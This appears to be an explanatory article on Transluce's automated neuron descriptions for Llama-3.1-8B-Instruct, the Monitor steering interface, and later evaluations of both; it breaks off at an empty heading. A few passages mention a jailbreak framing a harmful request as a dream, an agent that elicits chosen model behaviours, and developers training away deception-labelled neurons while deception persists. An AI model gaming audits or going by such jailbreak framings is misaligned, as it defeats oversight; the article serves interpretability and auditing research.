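# Jacob Steinhardt and Transluce's automated neuron descriptions and Monitor interface

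## What Transluce released in October 2024 and why

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds software for examining AI systems. Its first releases included a written description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model whose weights Meta had made public, and Monitor, an interface that shows which of those neurons are active during a chat and lets the user change them. A neuron is a small computing unit inside the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 of them. Training, not an engineer, determined what each one responds to, so anyone who wants to know has to work it out afterwards.

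Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched the lab on 23 October 2024. Steinhardt, its chief executive, is a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and was earlier a research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a conference biography. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, is also a research scientist at MIT, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*, a profile from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. She had already co-led work on MAIA, an AI agent that is given a neuron, proposes test inputs, looks at the neuron's responses and plans its next experiment from them. (Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, places MAIA in the same line of research as the neuron descriptions.)

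Alongside the descriptions and Monitor, the lab released a behaviour elicitation agent, which automatically searches for ways to make a model such as GPT-4o show a behaviour the user specifies.

Steinhardt co-founded and runs Transluce, but he is the fifth of six authors on both tools. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) presented the descriptions. Its authors are, in order, Dami Choi, Vincent Huang, Kevin Meng, Daniel D. Johnson, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, and it lists Choi and Schwettmann as contacts for questions. For Monitor, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the lab, cites a write-up by Meng, Huang, Neil Chowdhury, Choi, Steinhardt and Schwettmann.

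### The founders' argument

Transluce gave its reasons in a launch letter signed "Jacob and Sarah", which Steinhardt posted the same day, under the name jsteinhardt, to LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. They wrote that even experts cannot reliably predict what an AI system will do once it is in use, and that people are adopting these systems very fast. They concluded that whether a model is safe to release should be a matter of public discussion, and that the tools behind this discussion therefore have to be scalable and open.

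Scalability matters because researchers who wanted to understand part of a model had mostly done it by hand, and Choi and colleagues add that the expense often confined them to narrow sets of behaviours. They report that when one of the team described neurons by hand, for comparison with the automatic method, the work took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was a small model even in 2024, but each of its neurons needs two descriptions, one for its positive and one for its negative activations. At that pace, describing them all would take about 55,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work.

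The founders propose using AI systems to explain models. They compare a person trying to understand a model to an explorer in a vast cavern, with teams of AI agents mapping its crevasses. They also appeal to the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' term for the observation that simple methods with a lot of data and computing power tend to beat methods that experts craft by hand. A model's inner workings produce enormous amounts of data, which would overwhelm a human reader but can be used to train another model.

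An explanation written by an AI is useful only if someone can tell when it is wrong, and having people check every neuron would undo the labour saved by automation. The plan needs a way to check descriptions automatically as well as write them, and much of the technical work on neuron descriptions has gone into checking them.

Companies that build AI have commercial reasons to find their own models safe, so Steinhardt and Schwettmann held that these companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety". They wanted the auditing tools to be open so that outsiders could use, test and criticise them. The letter's plan was to release the tools as open source, apply them in public to models whose weights anyone can download, let others find the faults, and only then take the tools to the leading AI companies and to governments. On 31 October, Transluce (2024) created a public repository with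 the code for both the neuron descriptions and Monitor, under the permissive MIT licence.

The founders have kept to this reasoning since. In a later appeal for donations, Transluce argued against letting AI developers "grade their own homework". A critic could make the same argument against the lab, because more than a third of its 2025 revenue came from people who work at companies it might have to criticise. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations had no conditions attached, and no AI developer paid the lab anything as an organisation that year. Because the code is open, a reader who distrusts the funding can rerun the analysis instead of relying on a promise of independence.

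### Two challenges from readers

Readers of the letter on LessWrong raised two difficulties. One wrote that the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". The verb comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A school that teaches to the test is the familiar case. The commenter preferred evaluation as a service, in which the lab keeps the test and runs it on request, because it would then know how many attempts each AI company had made. (The count matters: a pass on the first try and a pass on the fortieth are very different pieces of evidence.)

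This directly conflicts with openness, because outsiders cannot vet a test they cannot see. Publishing the method but keeping the test questions private would meet part of the objection. The neuron descriptions do not grade a model, so in October 2024 there was no score to game. But the letter's stated goal is an industry standard, which companies would try to meet. If a regulator ever asked that no neuron described as concerning deception be active in a given test, a developer could train the model until those neurons stopped activating, and the deception might continue through others.

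The other commenter asked how the tools could work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. The letter lists both, along with the much smaller Llama, among the models the suite can handle. That is true of the suite as a whole, but not of every tool in it. Describing a neuron requires recording its activations over a large body of text. Monitor has to read activations while the model runs and overwrite them when the user asks for a change. Both need access to the model's internals, which outsiders have for Llama but not for GPT-4o. The elicitation agent only needs to send prompts and read the answers, which any paying customer can do.

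The two tools that examine a model's internals can be used on closed models only with the developer's consent. Transluce has since worked on that problem by political means. Its *Governance* page lists a December 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and a September 2026 open letter in which more than 200 signatories ask all the leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators. Both came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs.

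### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the list has 4,096 entries. It then passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds something to it:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the *residual stream*. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's list separately. Each layer's MLP is made of 14,336 neurons.

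A neuron takes two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream; call them *a* and *b*. Its *activation*, the single number it outputs at that token, is

activation = SiLU(*a*) × *b*

where SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. So *a* acts as a gate. If *a* is −5, the first factor is about −0.03 and the neuron stays close to silent for any moderate *b*. If *a* is 3 and *b* is −2, the activation is about −5.7. Strong activations can thus have either sign, which is why Transluce describes a neuron's positive and negative firing separately. The activation finally scales a fixed list of 4,096 numbers belonging to that neuron, and the result goes back into the residual stream, where later layers can read it.

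Some neurons have an obvious theme. One in Choi and colleagues' write-up fires on reinforcement learning vocabulary, such as "off-policy" and "confidence". Other neurons respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these *polysemantic*.

The usual explanation is *superposition*: a model has more concepts to keep track of than it has neurons, so it stores a concept as a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. For example, two neurons can store three concepts, A, B and C, if each concept has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. Concept A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). The test for a concept multiplies the neurons' current values by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. A total below zero means the concept is absent. If only B is present, the test for B gives 1 and the tests for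 A and C give −0.5, so all three tests are correct. If A and B occur together, however, the tests for A and B each give only 0.5, a weaker signal. Superposition therefore works best when concepts seldom occur together, and most concepts are rare enough for that.

The first neuron's activation changes for A, B and C, so no short description of that neuron alone would be both true and informative, even though the model encodes all three systematically. Choi and colleagues found what may be a real instance of this in neurons with a biblical theme that were active on examples unrelated to the Bible. They suggested superposition as a possible cause.

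A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations to try to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns each list of numbers into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and its decoder learns to rebuild the original list from the few nonzero features. An eightfold expansion of Llama's 4,096 numbers gives 32,768 features. Researchers hope that having more features available, with a penalty on using many at once, will lead each feature to represent one concept. In the toy case, a successful SAE would have three features, one each for A, B and C.

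Training SAEs takes computing power, and because SAEs reconstruct a model's activations only approximately, they leave part of them unexplained. Still, when Transluce began, many researchers thought neurons were too muddled to be worth interpreting one by one. Choi and colleagues chose to describe neurons because they found the descriptions useful without the extra computation SAEs require. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later provided experimental support for that choice.

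### OpenAI's attempt in 2023

Transluce's method for automatically describing neurons builds on *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which OpenAI published in May 2023. In that project, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

The procedure had three steps. To *explain* a neuron, GPT-4 received text excerpts marked with the neuron's activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short statement of what the neuron responded to. To *simulate* the neuron, GPT-4 received only that statement and some text, and predicted the activation at each token. Given the statement "names of weekdays" and the sentence "We meet on Tuesday", it should predict a high number at "Tuesday" and low ones elsewhere. Each prediction was an average of the possible values, weighted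 by the probability GPT-4 gave each, so 70% on 8 and 30% on 2 gave 6.2. To *score* the statement, the team compared the predictions with the neuron's real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the statement didn't help predict the activations.

William Saunders devised the simulating and scoring, which was the clever part because it allowed machine-written explanations to be tested automatically. Choi and colleagues report that the explanations scored only 0.151 on average, and OpenAI itself said that the "vast majority" scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had explanations that reached 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers. Scores fell steeply as the explained model grew, which made the method less promising for the models people actually talk to.

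These figures are old and are little guide to how well a current model would do the same task. Even at the time, a low score was hard to interpret. The explanation might be wrong, or it might be right but the simulator might have failed to apply it. The neuron might also be polysemantic, in which case no short explanation would score well. Choi and colleagues set out to improve the explainer and the simulator, which can fix the first two problems but doesn't help with a neuron that has no single theme.

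## How the neuron descriptions are written, chosen and scored

Choi and colleagues used the three steps of OpenAI's method (explain, simulate, score), but had the explainer write many descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. To make this feasible for 458,752 neurons, they replaced OpenAI's large prompted models with small ones trained for each job.

### Collecting exemplars

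The team first looked for the text that each neuron responds to most strongly. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and chatbots, and on ten billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used both because Meta trained Llama on web text before making it into a chat model. Each excerpt had at most 95 tokens. The first 30 were always the standard opening of a Llama chat, so the model processed web text as if a user had typed it.

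For each neuron, the team ranked the excerpts by the neuron's highest activation anywhere in each one. The top excerpts are the neuron's *exemplars*. The team also ranked the excerpts by most negative activation, which gave a separate set for the other polarity. The two sets are often related. One neuron's positive exemplars mention the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers, while its negative exemplars mention Portland, Puget Sound and new homes in Washington State. A single description such as "regions of the United States" would not show that the sign of the activation separates east from west.

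The team also split the text into equal training, validation and test parts. The explainer receives only training exemplars. The team uses the validation part to choose the winning description, and the test part to check winners on text that was not used to choose them.

### Writing the candidates

The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Its prompt contained instructions, a solved example and 10 to 20 exemplars. Choi and colleagues kept the text of each exemplar whole and put double curly brackets around the tokens with high activations, whereas OpenAI's 2023 prompt listed every token next to its activation in a long column.

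They then sampled *k* candidate descriptions, varying the exemplars and the solved example between samples so that the candidates would differ. Their write-up shows five candidates for the positive activations of neuron 8,883 in layer 31 (L31/N8883). The neuron's exemplars look unrelated: a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian explanation of some data sets, a Linux bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes.

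| Candidate description (shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Delimited terms, particularly technical words | 0.04 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The winning candidate is about spelling. The four excerpts contain "ABLE", "наборов", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito", which all include the letters "ab" in Latin or Cyrillic script. The "stability" candidate looks close to correct, but the explainer seems to have interpreted "stab" as a topic instead of a string of letters. The five scores average 0.25, so a single sampled description would probably have been poor.

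### Computing the simulation score

To score a candidate, the simulator reads it together with 25 excerpts from the validation part, the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly and 5 chosen at random. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 at every token. The random excerpts penalise broad descriptions. Given the description "technical words", for example, the simulator will predict activity in many texts where the neuron does not fire.

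The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activations *a*, taken over all the tokens of all 25 excerpts together:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²]

Here p̄ and ā are the averages of the predictions and of the activations. Suppose that a neuron for deadlines has activations of 0, 8, 0 and 4 on the words "Essay due on Friday", and that the simulator predicts 2, 6, 0 and 4 from the description "deadlines". Both averages are 3, the top of the fraction is 28 and the bottom is √(20 × 44) ≈ 29.7, so the score is 0.94. The simulator might predict 4, 4, 2 and 2 from the description "schoolwork", which would score 0.30. Halving every prediction would not change either score, because correlation does not depend on the overall scale of the numbers.

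### Training the simulator and the explainer

The team had about 23 million descriptions to score, with 25 candidates for each polarity of each neuron. A simulator that works from a prompt alone has to be a large model, and its prompts are long. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training it further on examples of this one task, to predict the activations directly from a description and a text.

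The training examples should pair accurate descriptions with real activations, but the team was still trying to produce accurate descriptions. So they first trained a simulator on about 105,000 examples from some 2,100 neurons, pairing each excerpt with a random candidate description, regardless of quality. This simulator was good enough to rank the candidates for 2,000 new neurons. They then trained a second simulator on only the top-ranked candidates and used it for everything afterwards.

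(Some neurons respond to the hidden markers that structure a chat, such as the one that opens a user's turn. At first the simulator could not score a description that named such a marker, because it read the name as the marker itself. The team added four new tokens to stand for them.)

The team improved the explainer by *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce the best outputs of another. Ordinary GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 neurons, and the simulator picked the best of each 50. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write those best descriptions directly. The distilled model wrote 25 candidates for each polarity of every neuron in Llama, and the best of each 25 went into the public database.

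Finally, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database entries for 8,000 neurons. The resulting explainer scored slightly higher than the distilled GPT-4o-mini, but it needed scarce graphics processors, so the database contains GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. In October 2024, Transluce released the weights of the Llama explainer and the simulator on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The Llama explainer's descriptions may therefore differ from those in the database.

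Writing the descriptions cost $15,951.40 in fees to OpenAI, and scoring them cost $5,174 in computing time:

($15,951.40 + $5,174) / 458,752 neurons ≈ $0.046 per neuron

That is about 2.3 cents per description, not counting the cost of training the simulators or of running Llama over billions of tokens to find the exemplars.

### How good the descriptions are

To provide a human comparison, four people described a few neurons. The person with the highest scores, a co-author of the write-up, then described 100 neurons chosen at random. This co-author saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could use the simulator to revise a description until its validation score went up. On the test part, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automatic description scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

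The explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the human made about three. The result shows that the whole procedure beats a careful expert on this measure, but it doesn't show whether the explainer or the expert would write the better description in a single attempt.

The simulator might also have been biased towards the automatic descriptions, because it had been trained on descriptions by a very similar explainer and could have been better at using that phrasing than a person's. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama that had no such training and used OpenAI's 2023 prompt. Both average scores fell considerably, to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The explainer still scored higher, though on 65 neurons instead of 75, and the statistical evidence for the difference was much weaker (p = 0.02, compared with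 0.000000004 before).

The same descriptions can score 0.61 or 0.38 depending on the simulator, so comparing scores means little unless the simulator is held fixed. These scores also can't be compared directly with the 0.151 that OpenAI reported in 2023, which came from a different simulator, subject model and text.

Scores vary considerably between neurons. They fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, their distribution has two peaks, one for neurons the explainer describes well and one for neurons it describes badly. The human's scores tended to be low on the same neurons as the explainer's, which suggests that some neurons are hard to describe in words.

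### What sampling more descriptions buys

The average score of the best candidate rises with *k* along a power law that levels off at a ceiling, roughly

score(k) = ceiling − c × k^(−p)

where *c* and *p* are positive constants fitted to the data. Under such a law, each doubling of *k* closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the first few extra samples help most. A curve fitted to the scores for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted those for 26 to 50. Distillation raised the ceiling as well as saving samples: ordinary GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 candidates to match what the distilled version achieves with 50.

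The descriptions scored lower when the prompt included more solved examples or asked the explainer to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), though both techniques commonly help language models. Choi and colleagues suspect that both make the candidates more alike, which would hurt because best-of-*k* works better with varied candidates. Four of the five candidates for L31/N8883 were poor, for example, but this didn't matter because only the best one is kept. The researchers point out that similarity cannot be the full explanation, since extra examples also lowered scores when *k* was 1 and there was only one candidate.

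The description chosen from many candidates scores well partly by luck on the excerpts used to choose it, so its validation score is a little too high. The team compared validation and test scores for 100 neurons and found an average difference of only 0.04. Most of their published scores, apart from the human comparison, are validation scores and carry this small bias.

### What a high score can miss

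The simulator is a neural network, and during fine-tuning it may have learned links between wording and activations that no person would recognise. It would then favour descriptions that people cannot use. Choi and colleagues list this as a limitation. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) make the same criticism of simulation scores in general, because a high score may reflect a good description or just a simulator that is good at matching patterns. The check with the untuned simulator helps, but that simulator is a language model too. For future work, Choi and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to have people predict activations from the descriptions and train the simulator to agree with them.

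The descriptions also cover only a neuron's strongest activations. But a neuron can matter to an answer when it is only moderately active, as Choi and colleagues observed. In those cases, the description is an extrapolation from the exemplars, and the score gives little evidence about whether the description is accurate.

Five random excerpts are also a weak test of precision. Random web text rarely contains a near miss, such as a passage on another branch of machine learning for a neuron that the database describes as responding to reinforcement learning. A description that is somewhat too broad can therefore still score well. The team noticed this problem when they tried out Monitor and called for a score that accounts for precision.

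### An independent test

The exemplars give evidence about which inputs activate a neuron, but not about the neuron's effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates on text about business competition. When they amplify it, the model writes about war. Together, the two observations suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

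The researchers tested descriptions of 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer, using data that Transluce had shared. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers held the neuron's activation at a high value while Llama continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two other neurons chosen at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

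Transluce's descriptions appear in the results as "MaxAct++". Plain "MaxAct" descriptions come from the same exemplars but are not selected from many candidates. The other two methods don't use exemplars. "VocabProj" uses a single matrix multiplication to find which words the neuron's output pushes the model towards. "TokenChange" amplifies the neuron on a few texts and records which words become more or less likely.

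| Descriptions | Input test passed (%) | Output test passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct++ (Transluce) | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| MaxAct | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Transluce's descriptions scored higher on the input test than every combination of methods that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that the simulation score reflects a real match between description and neuron, since the input test doesn't use a simulator. However, the pass mark is lenient. A description unrelated to its neuron would pass about half the time, and a vague one could pass easily. The selection procedure added 4.2 points over plain MaxAct, which is a modest gain given that it requires 25 times as many descriptions.

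On the output test, Transluce's descriptions did only 5.7 points better than guessing, and both other methods did better. No method passed even half the time, so some of this is due to the neurons rather than the descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, so amplifying one feature there has little visible effect. Still, a user who reads that a neuron "fires on legal terms" has good reason to expect it to be active on a contract, but much less reason to expect that amplifying it will make the model write about law.

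### Explainers trained on activations

Since then, researchers have trained explainers that read a model's activations directly, without exemplars. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which Steinhardt co-wrote, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert an internal direction of a model into an explainer as if it were a word, and train the explainer to describe it. They modeled their simulator on Transluce's. An 8-billion-parameter Llama got a simulation score of 0.51 when explaining its own activations, compared with 0.34 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama explaining the same activations, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

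Transluce's predictive concept decoders compress a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a second model uses that list to answer questions about the first model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues used the 2024 pipeline to label all 32,768 concepts. In one test, they tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful request in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for the other methods, which included asking Llama itself.

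Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use no labels. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from those words, and the two are trained together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals, but that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a roughly constant rate throughout training. As with the simulation score, a description can be useful to the model reading it without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which training to rebuild activations lowered the plausibility of the descriptions from 21% to 7.6%.

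## How Monitor finds active concepts and changes them

The database holds more than 900,000 descriptions, almost all of them irrelevant to any one chat. Monitor is designed to find the few that are relevant. In one demonstration published with Monitor, Meng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct who Nicholas Carlini is. (Carlini researches the security of machine learning systems.) Llama answered that it didn't know, but Monitor showed that neurons with descriptions about cybersecurity were active.

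### Ranking the neurons

While Llama processes a chat, Monitor records each neuron's activation at each token. Comparing these numbers directly would be misleading, because some neurons routinely produce larger activations than others. Monitor therefore divides each activation by an extreme value for that neuron, one that it passes on only about one token in 100,000:

normalised activation = activation / the neuron's extreme value

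A neuron with an activation of 6 and an extreme value of 4 scores 1.5, while one with an activation of 22 and an extreme value of 20 scores 1.1. The first ranks higher although its activation is much smaller. Each neuron has a second extreme value for its negative activations.

By default, Monitor lists a neuron only if its activation is this extreme somewhere in the chat and Transluce's pipeline marked its description as interesting. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) reconstructed these defaults from the public source code. The lists they exported from Monitor still contained 35,416 to 80,809 neurons per chat, roughly 8 to 18% of the model's neurons.

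An unusually active neuron may have no effect on the reply. Monitor can instead rank neurons by attribution, which estimates how much each one contributed to a particular token. The user chooses a token in the reply, and Monitor computes

attribution = *e* × ∂*z*/∂*e*

where *e* is the neuron's activation and *z* is the logarithm of the probability that Llama gave to the chosen token. The gradient ∂*z*/∂*e* is the rate at which *z* changes as *e* changes. If *e* is 2 and the gradient is 0.15, the attribution is 0.30. Setting the neuron to zero should then lower *z* by about 0.30, which multiplies the token's probability by e^(−0.30) ≈ 0.74. A probability of 40% would fall to about 30%, a cut of roughly a quarter. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the gradient stays at 0.15 all the way from 2 down to 0.

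### Grouping them by meaning

Nobody can read tens of thousands of descriptions for one chat, so Monitor groups similar ones. Meng and colleagues call this part the AI linter, after the programs that scan code for suspicious passages. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini shortens each description.
2. An OpenAI embedding model turns each shortened description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
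3. A clustering algorithm starts with every description on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It stops when the average distance between the closest groups is more than 0.6.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group and rates its coherence from 1 (very similar descriptions) to 7.

For example, "computer viruses" and "hacking tools" might be 0.3 apart, while "railway stations" might be 0.7 from the first and 0.8 from the second. The algorithm would merge the first two. "Railway stations" would be 0.75 from the merged group on average, so it would stay separate. The linter can then flag groups that seem out of place in the chat, which the user may want to suppress.

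### Steering with a typed phrase

To change Llama's behaviour, the user types a phrase such as "fish". Monitor retrieves the 500 or 50 neurons whose descriptions best match the phrase and clamps them, holding their activations at a fixed value while Llama runs. A value of zero suppresses the neurons and a high value strengthens them. The user also chooses which tokens the clamp applies to. In a second demonstration, Meng and colleagues strengthened fish neurons for a character called Alice and bird neurons for a character called Bob, to give each a separate theme in the same text.

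A reader commenting on Transluce's launch letter reported using Monitor to correct Llama's answer that "berry" contains no letter *r*. The reader found active groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then correctly answered two. This is one anecdote, and the reader did not mention suppressing unrelated neurons for comparison, which would have shown whether the rupee neurons in particular caused the error.

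Steering by description can go wrong because, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test showed, the descriptions are a weak guide to a neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from the same Llama model. A neuron in layer 28 makes Llama more likely to say "John", whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel, but the neuron's 2024 description doesn't mention John. A user trying to suppress "John" would probably miss this neuron, and suppressing it for another reason could accidentally remove the name from an answer. Clamping hundreds of neurons at once makes such accidents more likely.

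Choosing neurons more carefully seems to help. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their exemplars, their automated descriptions and the concepts they add to the output. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as methods that need training.

Meng and colleagues concede that a user doesn't need Monitor to find out what information Llama has about Carlini, because asking the model to guess is enough. The successful guess suggests that the active neurons reflected a real association with the name. Monitor helped by giving the user a reason to ask again. But Meng and colleagues presented it as a technical demonstration, and a few chosen chats can't show how often its hints are useful or misleading.

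### What 54 moral prompts activated

Dasdan and colleagues used Monitor more systematically, giving Llama 54 moral prompts and exporting the neurons and groups that Monitor listed for each. Thirty-one of the prompts were versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. These versions changed either how the trolley is diverted, for example with a lever, a bribe or a military order, or who the people are. The other 23 prompts covered other dilemmas, policy questions, questions about ethics itself and role-playing scenarios.

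The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm" or "justice", unless they had excluded it as a false match. About 5% of the neurons they kept in each set of prompts counted as ethics-related. The highest-ranked of these had a median rank of 3 in the trolley sets and 9 in the other sets.

Many of the large groups had no obvious connection to ethics. For one lever version, the five largest were about medicine and science, trains, mathematics, law, and the Bible. The largest group about ethics ranked eighth. Sport was among the ten largest groups for 8 of 17 prompts in one set, including prompts that had nothing to do with sport.

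Dasdan and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from their results, which don't show that Llama relies more on concepts like trains and sport than on ethics to answer moral questions. They never changed a neuron to see whether Llama's verdict changed. Neurons for medicine, law or numbers might be doing the moral reasoning, since a good answer to a medical dilemma requires medical knowledge. They also didn't test comparable non-moral prompts, so it's unclear whether 5% is a lot.

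The group titles are weaker evidence than the descriptions. A simulator has at least tested each description against its neuron's activations, but a title is only GPT-4o-mini's summary of several descriptions. The exports also don't record which token a neuron fired on, so an ethics-related neuron may have responded to the moral language in Llama's reply rather than to the question.

The rankings may not be very repeatable, because the study kept only one reply per prompt for each type of export. Two prompts happened to differ only in spacing, but their lists shared only six of the top ten neurons. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was fourth on one list and second on the other.

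### Tracing how the neurons work together

Monitor shows which concepts are active, but not how the model uses them. If neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for capital cities are all active, the model may be using them to find the answer, or they may just be associated with words in the question. Finding out which requires identifying the *circuit*, the set of neurons that produces a behaviour and their effects on one another.

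Arora and colleagues trace circuits with RelP, a better attribution method that they developed at the same time as another research group. Like Monitor, RelP multiplies an activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient on a simplified version of the model that treats nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers for the current input. For example, SiLU(*a*) equals *a* × σ(*a*), where σ(*a*) lies between 0 and 1. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at *a* = −1.28, where its gradient is zero, so the ordinary method attributes nothing to *a*. RelP holds σ(*a*) at its current value of 0.22 and correctly attributes the whole output, −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, to *a*.

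RelP also corrects the double-counting that multiplication causes. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, the ordinary method attributes the full 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradient, so each factor gets 3 and the total is 6.

To test the method, Arora and colleagues used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", which the model should continue with "like" and not "likes". They measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb. Then they kept only the neurons with the highest attributions and set all the others to their average activations. Suppose that the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the model with every neuron at its average by 0, and the circuit alone by 3.8. The circuit's *faithfulness* is then 3.8/4 = 0.95. They also did the reverse and removed only the circuit, which should make the preference disappear if the circuit is complete. About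 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. (These experiments used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before its training as a chat model.)

The researchers then traced how the chat model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons with high attributions. They read the 2024 descriptions of these neurons, picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had earlier found the same kinds of steps in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

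Steering gave evidence that most of these groups do what their names suggest. For example, when Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama named the capitals of other states instead. The exception was the "state" group. Steering it didn't change the top answer, even though its neurons had high attributions and sensible descriptions. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made Llama answer with the state instead of its capital.

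The descriptions needed a lot of interpretation. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group has a description mostly about Houston. A Monitor user who saw the first description in a list would have little reason to connect it with Austin. The researchers could make the connection because they already knew the question and the steps they were looking for.

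*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this interpretation. It records which words in the prompt make each neuron fire and which possible answers the neuron makes more or less likely. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, then has language models describe each group. To describe the inputs, it reuses Transluce's 2024 explainer and simulator.

On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers set one of the automatic groups to zero, the probabilities changed as follows:

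| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

Removing most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers. In another test, an expert and the language models described the same eight hand-made groups. Their average scores were almost equal for describing the inputs (0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the models), but the models scored higher for describing the effects on answers (0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert). As with the original neuron descriptions, the models had an advantage because the system kept the best of 20 attempts.

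### Neurons or SAE features?

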